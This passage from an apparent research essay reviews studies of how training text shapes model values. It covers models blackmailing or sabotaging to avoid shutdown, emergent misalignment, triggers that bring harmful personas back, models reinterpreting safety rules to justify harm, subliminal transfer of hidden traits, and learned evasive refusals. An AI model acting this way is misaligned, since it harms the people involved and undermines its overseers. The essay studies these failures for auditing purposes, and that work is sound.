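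The models also did well on new sets of questions, but much less well on new kinds of cue. After training on inserted words, Llama reached only 0.18 on opinions, and Qwen showed no transfer. Training on opinions didn't carry over to inserted words. A model that has learned to disclose a teacher's opinion may therefore still not disclose a bias toward long answers. Developers would have to train on many kinds of cue and then test on kinds left out of training.

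Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers before training and didn't update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure. They tested only models with 8 billion parameters, and the trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence.

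Developers could in theory apply the same kind of reward to constitutions. They could ask the judge for a verdict with and without a principle, and reward it for citing the principle only when the two verdicts differ. This would discourage the judge from citing principles that didn't affect its verdict, but it would require extra verdicts for every training example. And when two principles are each enough to rule out an answer, removing either one wouldn't change the verdict, so the reward would teach the judge to cite neither.

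More accurate explanations would make the log more informative, but its text still wouldn't be a cause of the decision. Cheah and colleagues gave the model its decision first and asked for an explanation afterwards, so even a perfect explanation would only report what had already happened. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what influenced a verdict. But correcting the critique wouldn't help the security consultant who wants to change a refusal, because developers would have to change whatever the critique had correctly identified.

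## Whether reasons in the training text change what is learned

Constitutional AI removes critiques before training, but developers can leave reasons in the text a model learns from. They can put them in the answers, teach them beforehand in separate documents, or state a purpose in the prompt. The gradient updates then depend on these reasons, so changing them can change the trained model. The experiments that test this mostly use explanations that developers commissioned, not logged critiques, but they indicate what effect a critique could have if a model were trained on it.

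### Answers that explain themselves

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train such behaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, on average, in fictional scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

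They generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it turned down the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, which they deleted before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. Again they kept only answers that turned down the unethical option, but these answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

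Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The reasons they studied were explanations in the answer itself, because they had switched off the model's separate reasoning.

But the two datasets differ in more than their reasons. In one answer written under the extra instructions, the model could alter performance data. It explains that this would be falsification, but it also plans to document the situation, object to the flawed criteria and go through proper channels. A model trained on such answers learns what to do instead of cheating as well as why it shouldn't cheat. The instructions may also have changed the length and tone of the answers. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap, but these other differences might.

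Another of their datasets, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, is closer to a self-training loop. Claude first drafted an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%. Reaching that rate with the earlier scenarios had taken 85 million tokens. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

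This is strong evidence that revising answers against a constitution can change how a model behaves in quite different situations. In training, the model only advised people, while in the tests it had tools and faced a dilemma itself. But the ablation removed the whole revision, so it can't show which part mattered. The rewritten answers may have contained better reasons, better advice or both.

Developers could test whether the ethical content of the reasons matters by changing only the reasons in every answer and keeping the advice, length and thoughtful tone the same. For example, the reason given to a user for not hiding a conflict of interest might change from "it would deceive people" to "you would probably get caught." If a model trained on the changed answers blackmailed engineers as rarely as one trained on the originals, the ethical content of the reasons did not cause the reduction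 in blackmail.

Writing out reasons may also affect the model's choice during the test itself. After training on the advice, Claude responded to one blackmail scenario by listing five options and arguing through them before it accepted its replacement. Training could have taught it to deliberate like this, and the deliberation could then have led to the better choice. An experimenter could test this by making the trained model act without writing anything first. If it went back to blackmail, the training would have taught it to consult reasons, but its decision would still depend on writing them out.

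### Reasons taught before the examples

Developers can also teach a model why it should behave in some way before they show it any examples. Kutasov and colleagues did this with documents about Claude's constitution and with stories in which an AI acts well and the narration describes its thinking. Training on both cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the stories contain good conduct as well as reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

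Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of the reasons better by keeping the examples the same. They trained two copies of a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of documents about the character an assistant should have. Both sets described the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable, accessible things and the other by a preference for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those tastes.

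The two models generalised differently. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, which the conversations had not covered. The model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Since the conversations were identical, the difference must come from the documents. The documents alone could have produced it by describing an assistant that likes affordable or American things. To check this, Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents without the cheese conversations, and these models showed the values less strongly. The conversations evidently strengthened whichever value the model had learned to associate with them.

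That still leaves open whether the explanation caused the effect or whether pairing a value with some cheeses was enough. One could test this with documents that give the assistant both values but explain its taste in cheese by only one of them. If the conversations then strengthened only that value, the explanation would be the likely cause.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on more serious behaviour. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it. In tests where the model worked as a company's email agent and learned that it might be replaced, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning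 without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

The advantage may shrink as the fine-tuning data grow. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to as many as 80,000, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions even without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. The test was then too easy to show any remaining difference. The documents also describe good behaviour, not just the reasons for it, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the explanations contributed.

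A further experiment bears more directly on that. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added more detailed subrules, to about the same length as the explanations. The amount of training text was also the same. They then looked for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. It occurred at these rates:

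| Model | Rules only | Rules with subrules | Rules with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The subrules helped too, so part of the benefit may come from more detail of any kind. But length can't explain why the explanations helped more. One would expect a reason to help by showing what a rule is for, which makes the rule harder to misread.

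### The same rules under three motivations

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less effect from a similar comparison. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, on three constitutions with the same five rules. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The first constitution gave no reasons for the rules. The second gave as the reason that the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, the model should refuse to help with weapons because other countries will adopt American AI only if they trust it.

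Each model first learned its constitution from synthetic documents. The researchers then fine-tuned it on answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with the constitution in its prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a judge model rewarding answers that followed the constitution.

Afterwards, the models cited the motivations they had learned. The researchers asked each model why it had recommended IBM over Fujitsu. The model with assigned rules answered that rule 4 required it to take the pro-American side. The model with the patriotic constitution answered that the choice would keep the business's technology under American control. This is weak evidence that the motivations guided the choices, because the reinforcement learning had rewarded both models for giving these reasons when asked.

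To test whether the motivations affected behaviour, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for breaking a rule. They rewrote harmful requests as maths problems, with variables to maximise and constraints to satisfy, and rewarded full answers to them. These are the shares of new requests, rewritten in the same way, that received seriously harmful answers:

| Earlier training | Before | After 60 steps |
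|---|---|---|
| None of the constitutions | 8.1% | 81.9% |
| One of the three constitutions | 1.4% at most | 55.0% to 64.3% |
| The constitution without reasons, minus its rule against harm | 0.7% at most | 58.7% |

The constitutions slowed the effect of the harmful training but didn't prevent it. After 120 steps, the models with constitutions gave harmful answers to 85% to 91% of the requests, compared with 92% for the model without one. The motivation for the rules made little difference.

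The last row of the table is more surprising. Khursheed and colleagues took the constitution without reasons, deleted its section on harm, removed the matching criteria from the judges, and repeated the training. The resulting model refused harmful maths problems as well as the others did, and the harmful training affected it about as slowly. The rule against harm therefore fails the necessity test in this experiment, though an auditor who saw a model refuse more often after training on a constitution with that rule would naturally credit it.

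One explanation is that the harm rule may have had little to add, because the model already refused every harmful request in its plain form before any of this training. Practice in checking requests against rules of any kind might have been enough to extend these refusals to harmful requests written as maths problems. Khursheed and colleagues' control shows only that the effect did not depend on the harm rule in particular.

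The constitutions did change how the models reasoned once they had learned to give harmful answers. By the end of the harmful training, models with constitutions reasoned that the rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without a constitution. For example, one model wrote that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Howe and Carroll had found similar motivated reasoning when the constitution was in the prompt, whereas these models had learned their constitutions in training.

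The patriotic constitution did not prevent this. When a request asked how to use stolen credit card details without detection, the model with assigned rules reasoned that the crime was not lethal. The patriotic model reasoned that the user only wanted an analysis, and the model without reasons argued that no violence was involved. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that explanations nearly eliminate policy misuse.

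Results differed between the motivations, but not consistently. Under one variant of the reward, in which the constitution judge scored only requests in plain form, the model with assigned rules gave harmful answers to 25% to 31% of the maths problems, compared with 53% to 65% for the patriotic model and 45% to 58% for the model without reasons. Before any harmful training, however, the patriotic model took harmful actions least often of the three in a version of the blackmail tests, at 3.7%, compared with 6.5% without reasons and 9.6% with assigned rules. (The original gpt-oss-20b did so in 2.4% of cases.) Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

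### One answer under several stated purposes

A reason can also appear in the prompt of a training example. The best-known case comes from work on emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it, and the models then misbehaved in ways unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

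*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from that work in which the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that the stated purpose makes the answer understandable without any bad intentions. The control changes only the stated reason for each answer and keeps the answers themselves the same, which Kutasov and colleagues' comparison does not do.

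Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. They begin each training example with a sentence that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour, then omit that sentence when they use the model. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model capitalised many of its later answers but almost always wrote them in English.

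The same method works on insecure code. When every training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but seldom misbehaved elsewhere. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked. The method failed with a placebo prompt that had nearly the same wording but mentioned only code and no errors, and with a meaningless string of characters. The effect therefore depends on the prompt's content, as the content test requires.

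The sentence about malice gives no good reason to write insecure code, as a class on computer security does, yet both prevented the broader misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt works by making the answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. They also regard the purposes given in the educational data as inoculation prompts.

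The mathematics of fine-tuning gives some support to this idea. Before a model assigns probabilities to tokens, it gives each possible token a score. If p is the probability it already assigns to the target token, the push on that token's score is

push = 1 − p

Suppose a model would write a certain insecure line with a probability of 2% after an ordinary request, and 70% after a prompt that describes the line as evil. The push from training on that line, one minus its probability, is 0.98 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. The same answer therefore changes the model less when the prompt already makes it likely. Kutasov and colleagues report what looks like the opposite effect. Misbehaviour fell further when they put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers during training, as one would expect if the instruction made good behaviour less likely.

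A text can thus change what a model learns by making the answer more predictable, whether or not it gives a good reason for that answer. If a self-training loop keeps critiques in the training prompt, a critique about privacy makes a refusal to help with the neighbour's wifi more predictable, so the model might learn less about refusing when no critique is present. Critiques that guide the answer effectively could therefore weaken the value change they were supposed to produce. Deleting the critique, as Constitutional AI does, avoids this problem.

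The prediction can depend on something the model learned only recently, though not reliably. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. When they then trained the model on capitalised Spanish answers, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct statement about Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than the direct statement about capitals.

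### Contexts that bring the behaviour back

A stated purpose may also limit where a model shows a behaviour without preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational code and put the usual test questions inside a prompt about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this prompt and almost never when the questions stood alone. Asked about gender roles, it once said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code hardly misbehaved in either setting. The effect varied between models and barely appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

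In GPT-4.1, the educational purpose thus seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary questions, but it also seems to have become a cue for that behaviour. An auditor who tested the model only with ordinary questions would conclude that the stated purpose had made the training harmless.

A cue can trigger the learned behaviour even when its meaning is reversed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with thousands of harmless ones. The system prompt used in training was a request to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without that prompt, the model almost never called itself Hitler, whereas models trained without the prompt did so 31% of the time. When tested with the prompt, it did so nearly every time, and it still did so at substantial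 rates when the prompt was changed to an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The rates varied a lot between runs, and after training with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of cues triggered the behaviour.

A self-training loop might be less vulnerable to this, because the model can train on answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer produced any misaligned answers. But Qwen3-32B did not get the same benefit from training on its own answers.

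In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid accidental cues by inventing a token that no user would type. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by this token. The documents give the mode as the reason for the misbehaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, using prompts that put it in that mode. When later prompts left out the token, the model gave harmful advice on 21% of similar questions, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents.

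The method reduced bad advice much less when the documents gave the token a harmless meaning, such as a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking. When the researchers trained models with reinforcement learning instead of written answers, these documents often failed to limit the misbehaviour at all.

Once training had linked the token to bad behaviour, however, a prompt that negated the special mode often still produced misaligned answers. This result came from models trained by reinforcement learning for both harmful advice and precise formatting. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the learned boundary depends more on the token than on its meaning in context, although the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

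Their other evidence fits this conclusion less well. English synonyms for the token often triggered misaligned answers too, though they share only its meaning. In the fine-tuned model, the ordinary English phrase "quarantine mode" raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. The models' answers seem to depend on a general resemblance to the training prompts, in wording or topic, and very little on what the sentence asserts.

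If logged critiques entered the training prompt, they could become cues in the same way. A model that had learned to refuse after critiques about privacy might also refuse when a user says that privacy is not at stake. It would then be responding to the words of the reason rather than its meaning, and would wrongly refuse the security consultant's request even though she explained that the network is hers.

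### What would reconcile the results

The experiments differ in what they held constant and in how far the tests were from the training:

| Experiment | Held constant | Varied | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, scenarios | Refusal of the unethical option | The whole answer, including its reasons | Similar scenarios |
| Li and colleagues, cheese | Conversations about cheese | The reason in earlier documents | Other products and politics |
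| Khursheed and colleagues | Five rules | The reason for following them | Behaviour that later rewards had encouraged |
| Educational code | Insecure code in the answers | The purpose in the request | Unrelated questions |

Reasons had their clearest effects where the examples could be generalised in more than one way. A taste for cream cheese is compatible with many opinions about fashion, so the documents could determine which opinions the model formed. Insecure code can be written out of malice or for teaching. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all three constitutions prohibited harmful answers and the later rewards favoured such answers, which left little ambiguity for the motivation to resolve.

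The three constitutions also had more in common than the two sets of documents about cheese. All three included an instruction to favour America, and they differed only in whether this value supported the other rules, whereas Li and colleagues taught their two models different values. A model may therefore readily learn an assistant's values but be less likely to learn which value explains which rule.

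Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions could be used to test this by asking both models about a Stilton made in Wisconsin. Under the patriotic constitution, the model should rate a foreign cheese more highly if its production moved to Wisconsin. Under the constitution with assigned rules, the rating should not depend on where the cheese is made. If the models' answers differed in this way, they would have learned to apply the reasons they were given, even though this didn't help them resist harmful training. If both rejected the Stilton, they would have learned to state their motivation without applying it.

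The quality of the reasons may matter too. The need for other countries to trust American AI is an indirect reason not to help someone make a weapon, and a model's pretraining may contain little that connects the two. The reasons in Li and colleagues' specification, by contrast, were about the behaviour itself, for example that fear of termination leads to bad judgment. Later training can also weaken the effects of such documents, whatever reasons they contain. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Stress-testing alignment midtraining* (2026), in which a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data erased these effects.

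A single experiment could combine the two designs. Researchers would train several copies of the same model on each of Li and colleagues' three specifications, measure policy misuse, apply Khursheed and colleagues' harmful rewards, and measure it again. If explanations reduced policy misuse before the rewards but not after them, both findings would hold: reasons would affect how a model extends its rules to new cases, but would not protect the rules against rewards for breaking them. If explanations made a difference before the rewards in the Qwen models but not in gpt-oss-20b, the disagreement would come from the models. Each specification needs several copies because a difference between single copies could be due to chance variation in training.

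## Value changes that no critique mentions

According to the logged critique, the wifi answer is faulty because hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revision fixes both faults, but it also has features that the critique didn't call for. It is two sentences long and stern, and it neither asks why the user needs a connection nor suggests asking the neighbour for the password. Training on the revision makes these features more likely as well. If most revisions share them, the trained model may become curt or less likely to ask about users' reasons, even if every critique is correct and every revision follows it.

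### Manner that comes with the correction

Similarly, models that Bai and colleagues over-trained by reinforcement learning could include stock reassurance in most answers to hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model answered that the idea is false and harmful, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen.

Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, which means pushing a score so high that it no longer measures what its designers wanted. They don't trace the phrases to particular verdicts, but the verdicts could all have been correct. If the kinder answer was also the less harmful one in many comparisons, the feedback model would have been right to choose it each time. The preference model could still have learned to reward reassurance wherever it occurs, and reinforcement learning would then have spread it to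 answers where it makes no sense.

Human labels had caused a similar problem before. Anthropic's earlier models often answered sensitive questions with "I can't answer that", and could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful prompts. The workers had to choose the more harmless answer, and an evasive answer is harmless, so every label could be correct and the model would still learn to avoid the subject.

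### Stances that nobody argued for

Training data can also change a model's opinions on subjects that its developers weren't trying to influence. For example, Bhatia and colleagues measured shifts on immigration in models trained on WildChat and Alpaca, which people use to teach models to follow instructions. To find out where the stances came from, they classified the answers in each dataset that dealt with their 11 topics. In WildChat, 72.3% of the sampled answers were neutral, probably because they came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive. The models apparently learned the most common stance in their training answers.

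A self-training loop can also change values that no critique mentions. Suppose a user asks a hostile question about immigrants, and the critique correctly calls the model's first answer racist. The revision might defend immigration, or it might set out both sides. Either would fix the racism, but training on thousands of revisions of one kind would shift the model's stance on immigration policy, which no critique had discussed. The ordinary helpful answers in the training mixture, which have no critiques, can have the same effect.

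Bhatia and colleagues also studied training on preferences. They report that two standard datasets changed models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. However, one algorithm, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, and labelled the supporting answer as better. Training on this dataset raised a Llama model's probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53 with an algorithm called DPO and by 0.15 with SimPO. The probability didn't change with PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model.

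A log of these verdicts would be identical in all three cases. Even if it included an excellent reason for each verdict, an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the model's stance had moved by half the scale or not at all. The result also depended on the algorithm and the strength of the penalty, and neither appears in a critique.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A careful reader could at least find these stances and habits in the training text. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) follows their procedure:

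1. Give a model a trait through its system prompt, for example "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher do an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of random numbers.
3. Delete every output that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining outputs.

In these experiments, researchers train a student model on numbers generated by a teacher that was prompted to prefer an animal, then ask the student about its favourite animal. They compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a model without that prompt. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead used a teacher fine-tuned to prefer owls, and kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned an owl in 300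 answers, while students trained on the teacher's numbers did so 55.6% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises: if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version shows why. Let the student have the starting weights and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by

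step = η Jᵀ J δ

and the part of this step that points along δ is proportional to

step · δ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls, numbers or wifi. The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves, or whether that is far enough to show the trait.

### The direction the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the transfer by what happens inside the student. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, pushes its behaviour in some direction, such as towards a liking for owls. Blank and colleagues measured two such vectors:

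v(teacher) = average of (activations with the owl prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

v(student) = average of (student's activations − original model's activations)

During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the trait without training. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the behaviour. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, its students hardly acquired the trait.

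On this account, the push towards owls also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student can reproduce that pattern by learning the same push, which also makes it like owls. The account also predicts which traits won't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector to the original model didn't change its preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for these animals either.

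A very simple pattern can pass a preference from teacher to student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in its answers. Small Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, though OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. A reader who checks revisions one at a time would not notice a shift in frequencies like this.

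### Transfer through rewritten text

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a test with ordinary language, which is closer to moral criticism than number sequences are. Teacher models that strongly favored an animal paraphrased sentences without changing their meaning, and student models were trained on the paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were about unrelated subjects, and by 18.1 points when they attacked dolphins, for example as vicious bullies. Training on a neutral model's paraphrases of the same attacks had no clear effect, so the frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result. A second judge model found that the teachers had softened fewer than 0.5% of the sentences.

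A revision is also a rewritten text, and an auditor would check its meaning. These results suggest that a revision with the right meaning could still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even a trait that the text argues against. The model that wrote the revisions in Constitutional AI tended to comply with harmful requests, so its refusals might conceivably carry some of that tendency. If they do, their content has a stronger effect, because Bai and colleagues found that the model trained on the revisions was less harmful than the model that wrote them.

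Checking that the training text is correct doesn't prevent the transfer either. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models that favoured a particular animal write solutions to maths problems. They removed solutions that had a wrong final answer or mentioned the animal, then trained student models on the rest. The probability that a student named the animal still rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models, ranging from 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 13.3 for Gemma 3 4B.

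### Why self-training favours the transfer

For some time, it looked as if subliminal learning required a teacher and student with the same initial weights. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that it does not. They trained students on numbers from many different teachers and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
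|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

So transfer between different models is possible but usually much weaker. These models were small and had never been trained as assistants, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. In a self-training loop, though, the model that generates the training data and the model trained on it are normally the same or closely related, and the effect is strongest in that case.

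The writer and the student must still differ in some way. If they had the same weights and the same prompt, the student would already write the same kind of text, and the updates would cancel out on average. In Constitutional AI, the writer had been trained for helpfulness, while the student started from a pretrained model, probably the one the writer was trained from. The writer also had an instruction, a critique and some worked examples in its context, which the script removed before training.

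Researchers call training on text whose prompt they have removed context distillation. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a special case of it. Let s* be the prompt that produced the data and s any other prompt. The average loss of the original model on that data, when given s, is

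L(s) = constant + KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

The KL term measures how much the answers under the two prompts differ. It is zero when s is s*, so no other prompt predicts the data better. With enough data, the prompt can therefore be identified from the answers, even if they never mention its subject. By the same reasoning, revisions may retain traces of everything in the writer's context, including a critique's accusing tone or the style of the worked examples. A critique could then affect the model in ways unrelated to its stated reason.

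A judge's scores can carry a trait too. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges can pass traits to a student through preference labels. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, went further and let the student see only its own writing and a score. It wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a copy of the same base model that loved elephants, for instance, scored each list by how probable it found it. Another student had a judge that loved tigers. To a first approximation, one update separates the students' preferences by

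ΔS ≈ η Σ d(c) · k(c)

Here d(c) is how much more the elephant judge favours list c than the tiger judge does, and k(c) is how much making c more likely also increases the preference for elephants over tigers. The preference spreads if lists with a higher d(c) also tend to have a higher k(c). With invented words, each judge favoured strings that shared letters with its animal's name.

Kim and Choi found a reliable shift towards the judge's animal in 18 of 46 settings. When they removed the part of the reward that differed between the judges, the shift disappeared in both settings they tested. They detected no transfer in any individual setting when the judge came from another model family or was much larger. The effects were small, and the animal students named in their answers changed detectably in only two settings. Judges that preferred rude or harsh answers shifted some students' choices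 about their own manner by up to one percentage point. In two of these twelve settings, the student moved away from the trait its judge preferred.

None of these experiments includes a loop of critique and revision. In most of them, the teacher has one strong trait, whereas a real model has many weak ones. The effect of repeated training is also largely untested. Vo and colleagues trained ten generations of students, each on numbers generated by the one before, and mentions of owls fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth. But each student started again from the original model. The trait might grow instead if one model kept training on its own output, a question Vo and colleagues leave to future work.

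### How large the unlogged changes are

One could defend the log by arguing that these changes are small compared with those proposed in the critiques. Some evidence supports this. Kim and Choi found only slight effects. In the five models that Yanagisawa and colleagues trained, maths accuracy rose by an average of 23 points, while preference for an animal rose by only 3.3. An early penalty for departing from the original model cut the gain in animal preference to 0.9 points and left the maths gain at 22.2. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands of examples.

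The last point doesn't help the defender much, because Constitutional AI used far more revisions than that. The reply is also weaker for changes in manner and stance than for hidden traits. A shift of 0.38 towards neutrality on immigration isn't a small change, and neither is the appearance of a stock phrase in most answers to hostile prompts.

Developers could settle the matter for a particular loop by measuring how much the model changed on subjects that the critiques did not address. Before training, someone who has read the log would sort a broad set of value questions into those it addresses and those it doesn't. Let Δⱼ be the change on topic j after training. The unlogged share is then

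U = Σ |Δⱼ| over topics the log does not address ÷ Σ |Δⱼ| over all topics

Suppose training raises refusals of privacy-invading requests by 40 points and neutrality on each of ten political topics by 8 points, and the critiques mention only privacy. The unlogged share of the total change is 80/120, or two thirds, although each unlogged change is much smaller than the logged one. The share depends on which questions the developers include and how they weight them, so they should also report each change separately. They would also need to know how much two runs on the same data differ by chance, because random changes add to both the unlogged sum and the total.

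A critique might still cause a value change on a topic it doesn't mention, if the model has generalised from, say, harm to politics. To check this, developers could have the model that wrote the revisions rephrase the original answers without any principle or critique, then train a second model on the rephrased answers. The critiques probably didn't cause any change that appears in both trained models.

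Whether a test detects a value change also depends on when and in what setting it is run. Yanagisawa and colleagues saw preferences rise sharply during training and then fade, so testing only the final model could miss them. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers under the usual system prompt and in none without it, although their activations were shifted in the teachers' direction in both cases. As with conditional misalignment, testing in only one setting can miss a change.

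### Accurate entries and missing ones

The tests of necessity, control and content all start from a logged critique, so they can't find value changes that no critique mentions. Every critique in a log could pass them even if the log left out a stock phrase, a new stance on immigration and a preference that spread through the wording of the revisions. Similarly, an accountant who checks each ledger entry against its invoice can find false entries, but to find unrecorded purchases she has to start from the goods in the warehouse. The traceability criterion applies to every value change, so an auditor has to start from changes in the model and look for the critiques, if any, that account for them.

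She could also search the training text for lessons that the log leaves out. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best predicts a dataset. It first learns a string of numbers that works in place of a prompt, then has the model put those numbers into words, and keeps the wording that makes the data most probable. They tested it on number sequences from teacher models that each loved one of four animals, and the recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

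If an auditor applied the method to revisions, it might return an instruction to reassure the user at the end of every answer, and the auditor could then check whether that request appeared in any critique. But Hu and colleagues tested it on data with one planted trait, and they knew which trait to look for. Revisions written under 16 principles would teach a model many things at once, so a short recovered prompt could easily leave some of them out.

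## Tracing a value change back to training examples

An auditor who has found a change in a model, such as more frequent refusals of requests that invade someone's privacy, can try to trace it back to the training examples that contributed to it. The most direct way is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes. But testing each of the million or so examples in Constitutional AI this way would take about a million training runs. Data attribution methods estimate each example's effect without retraining. The best-known method uses influence functions, an old tool from statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

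### The influence function

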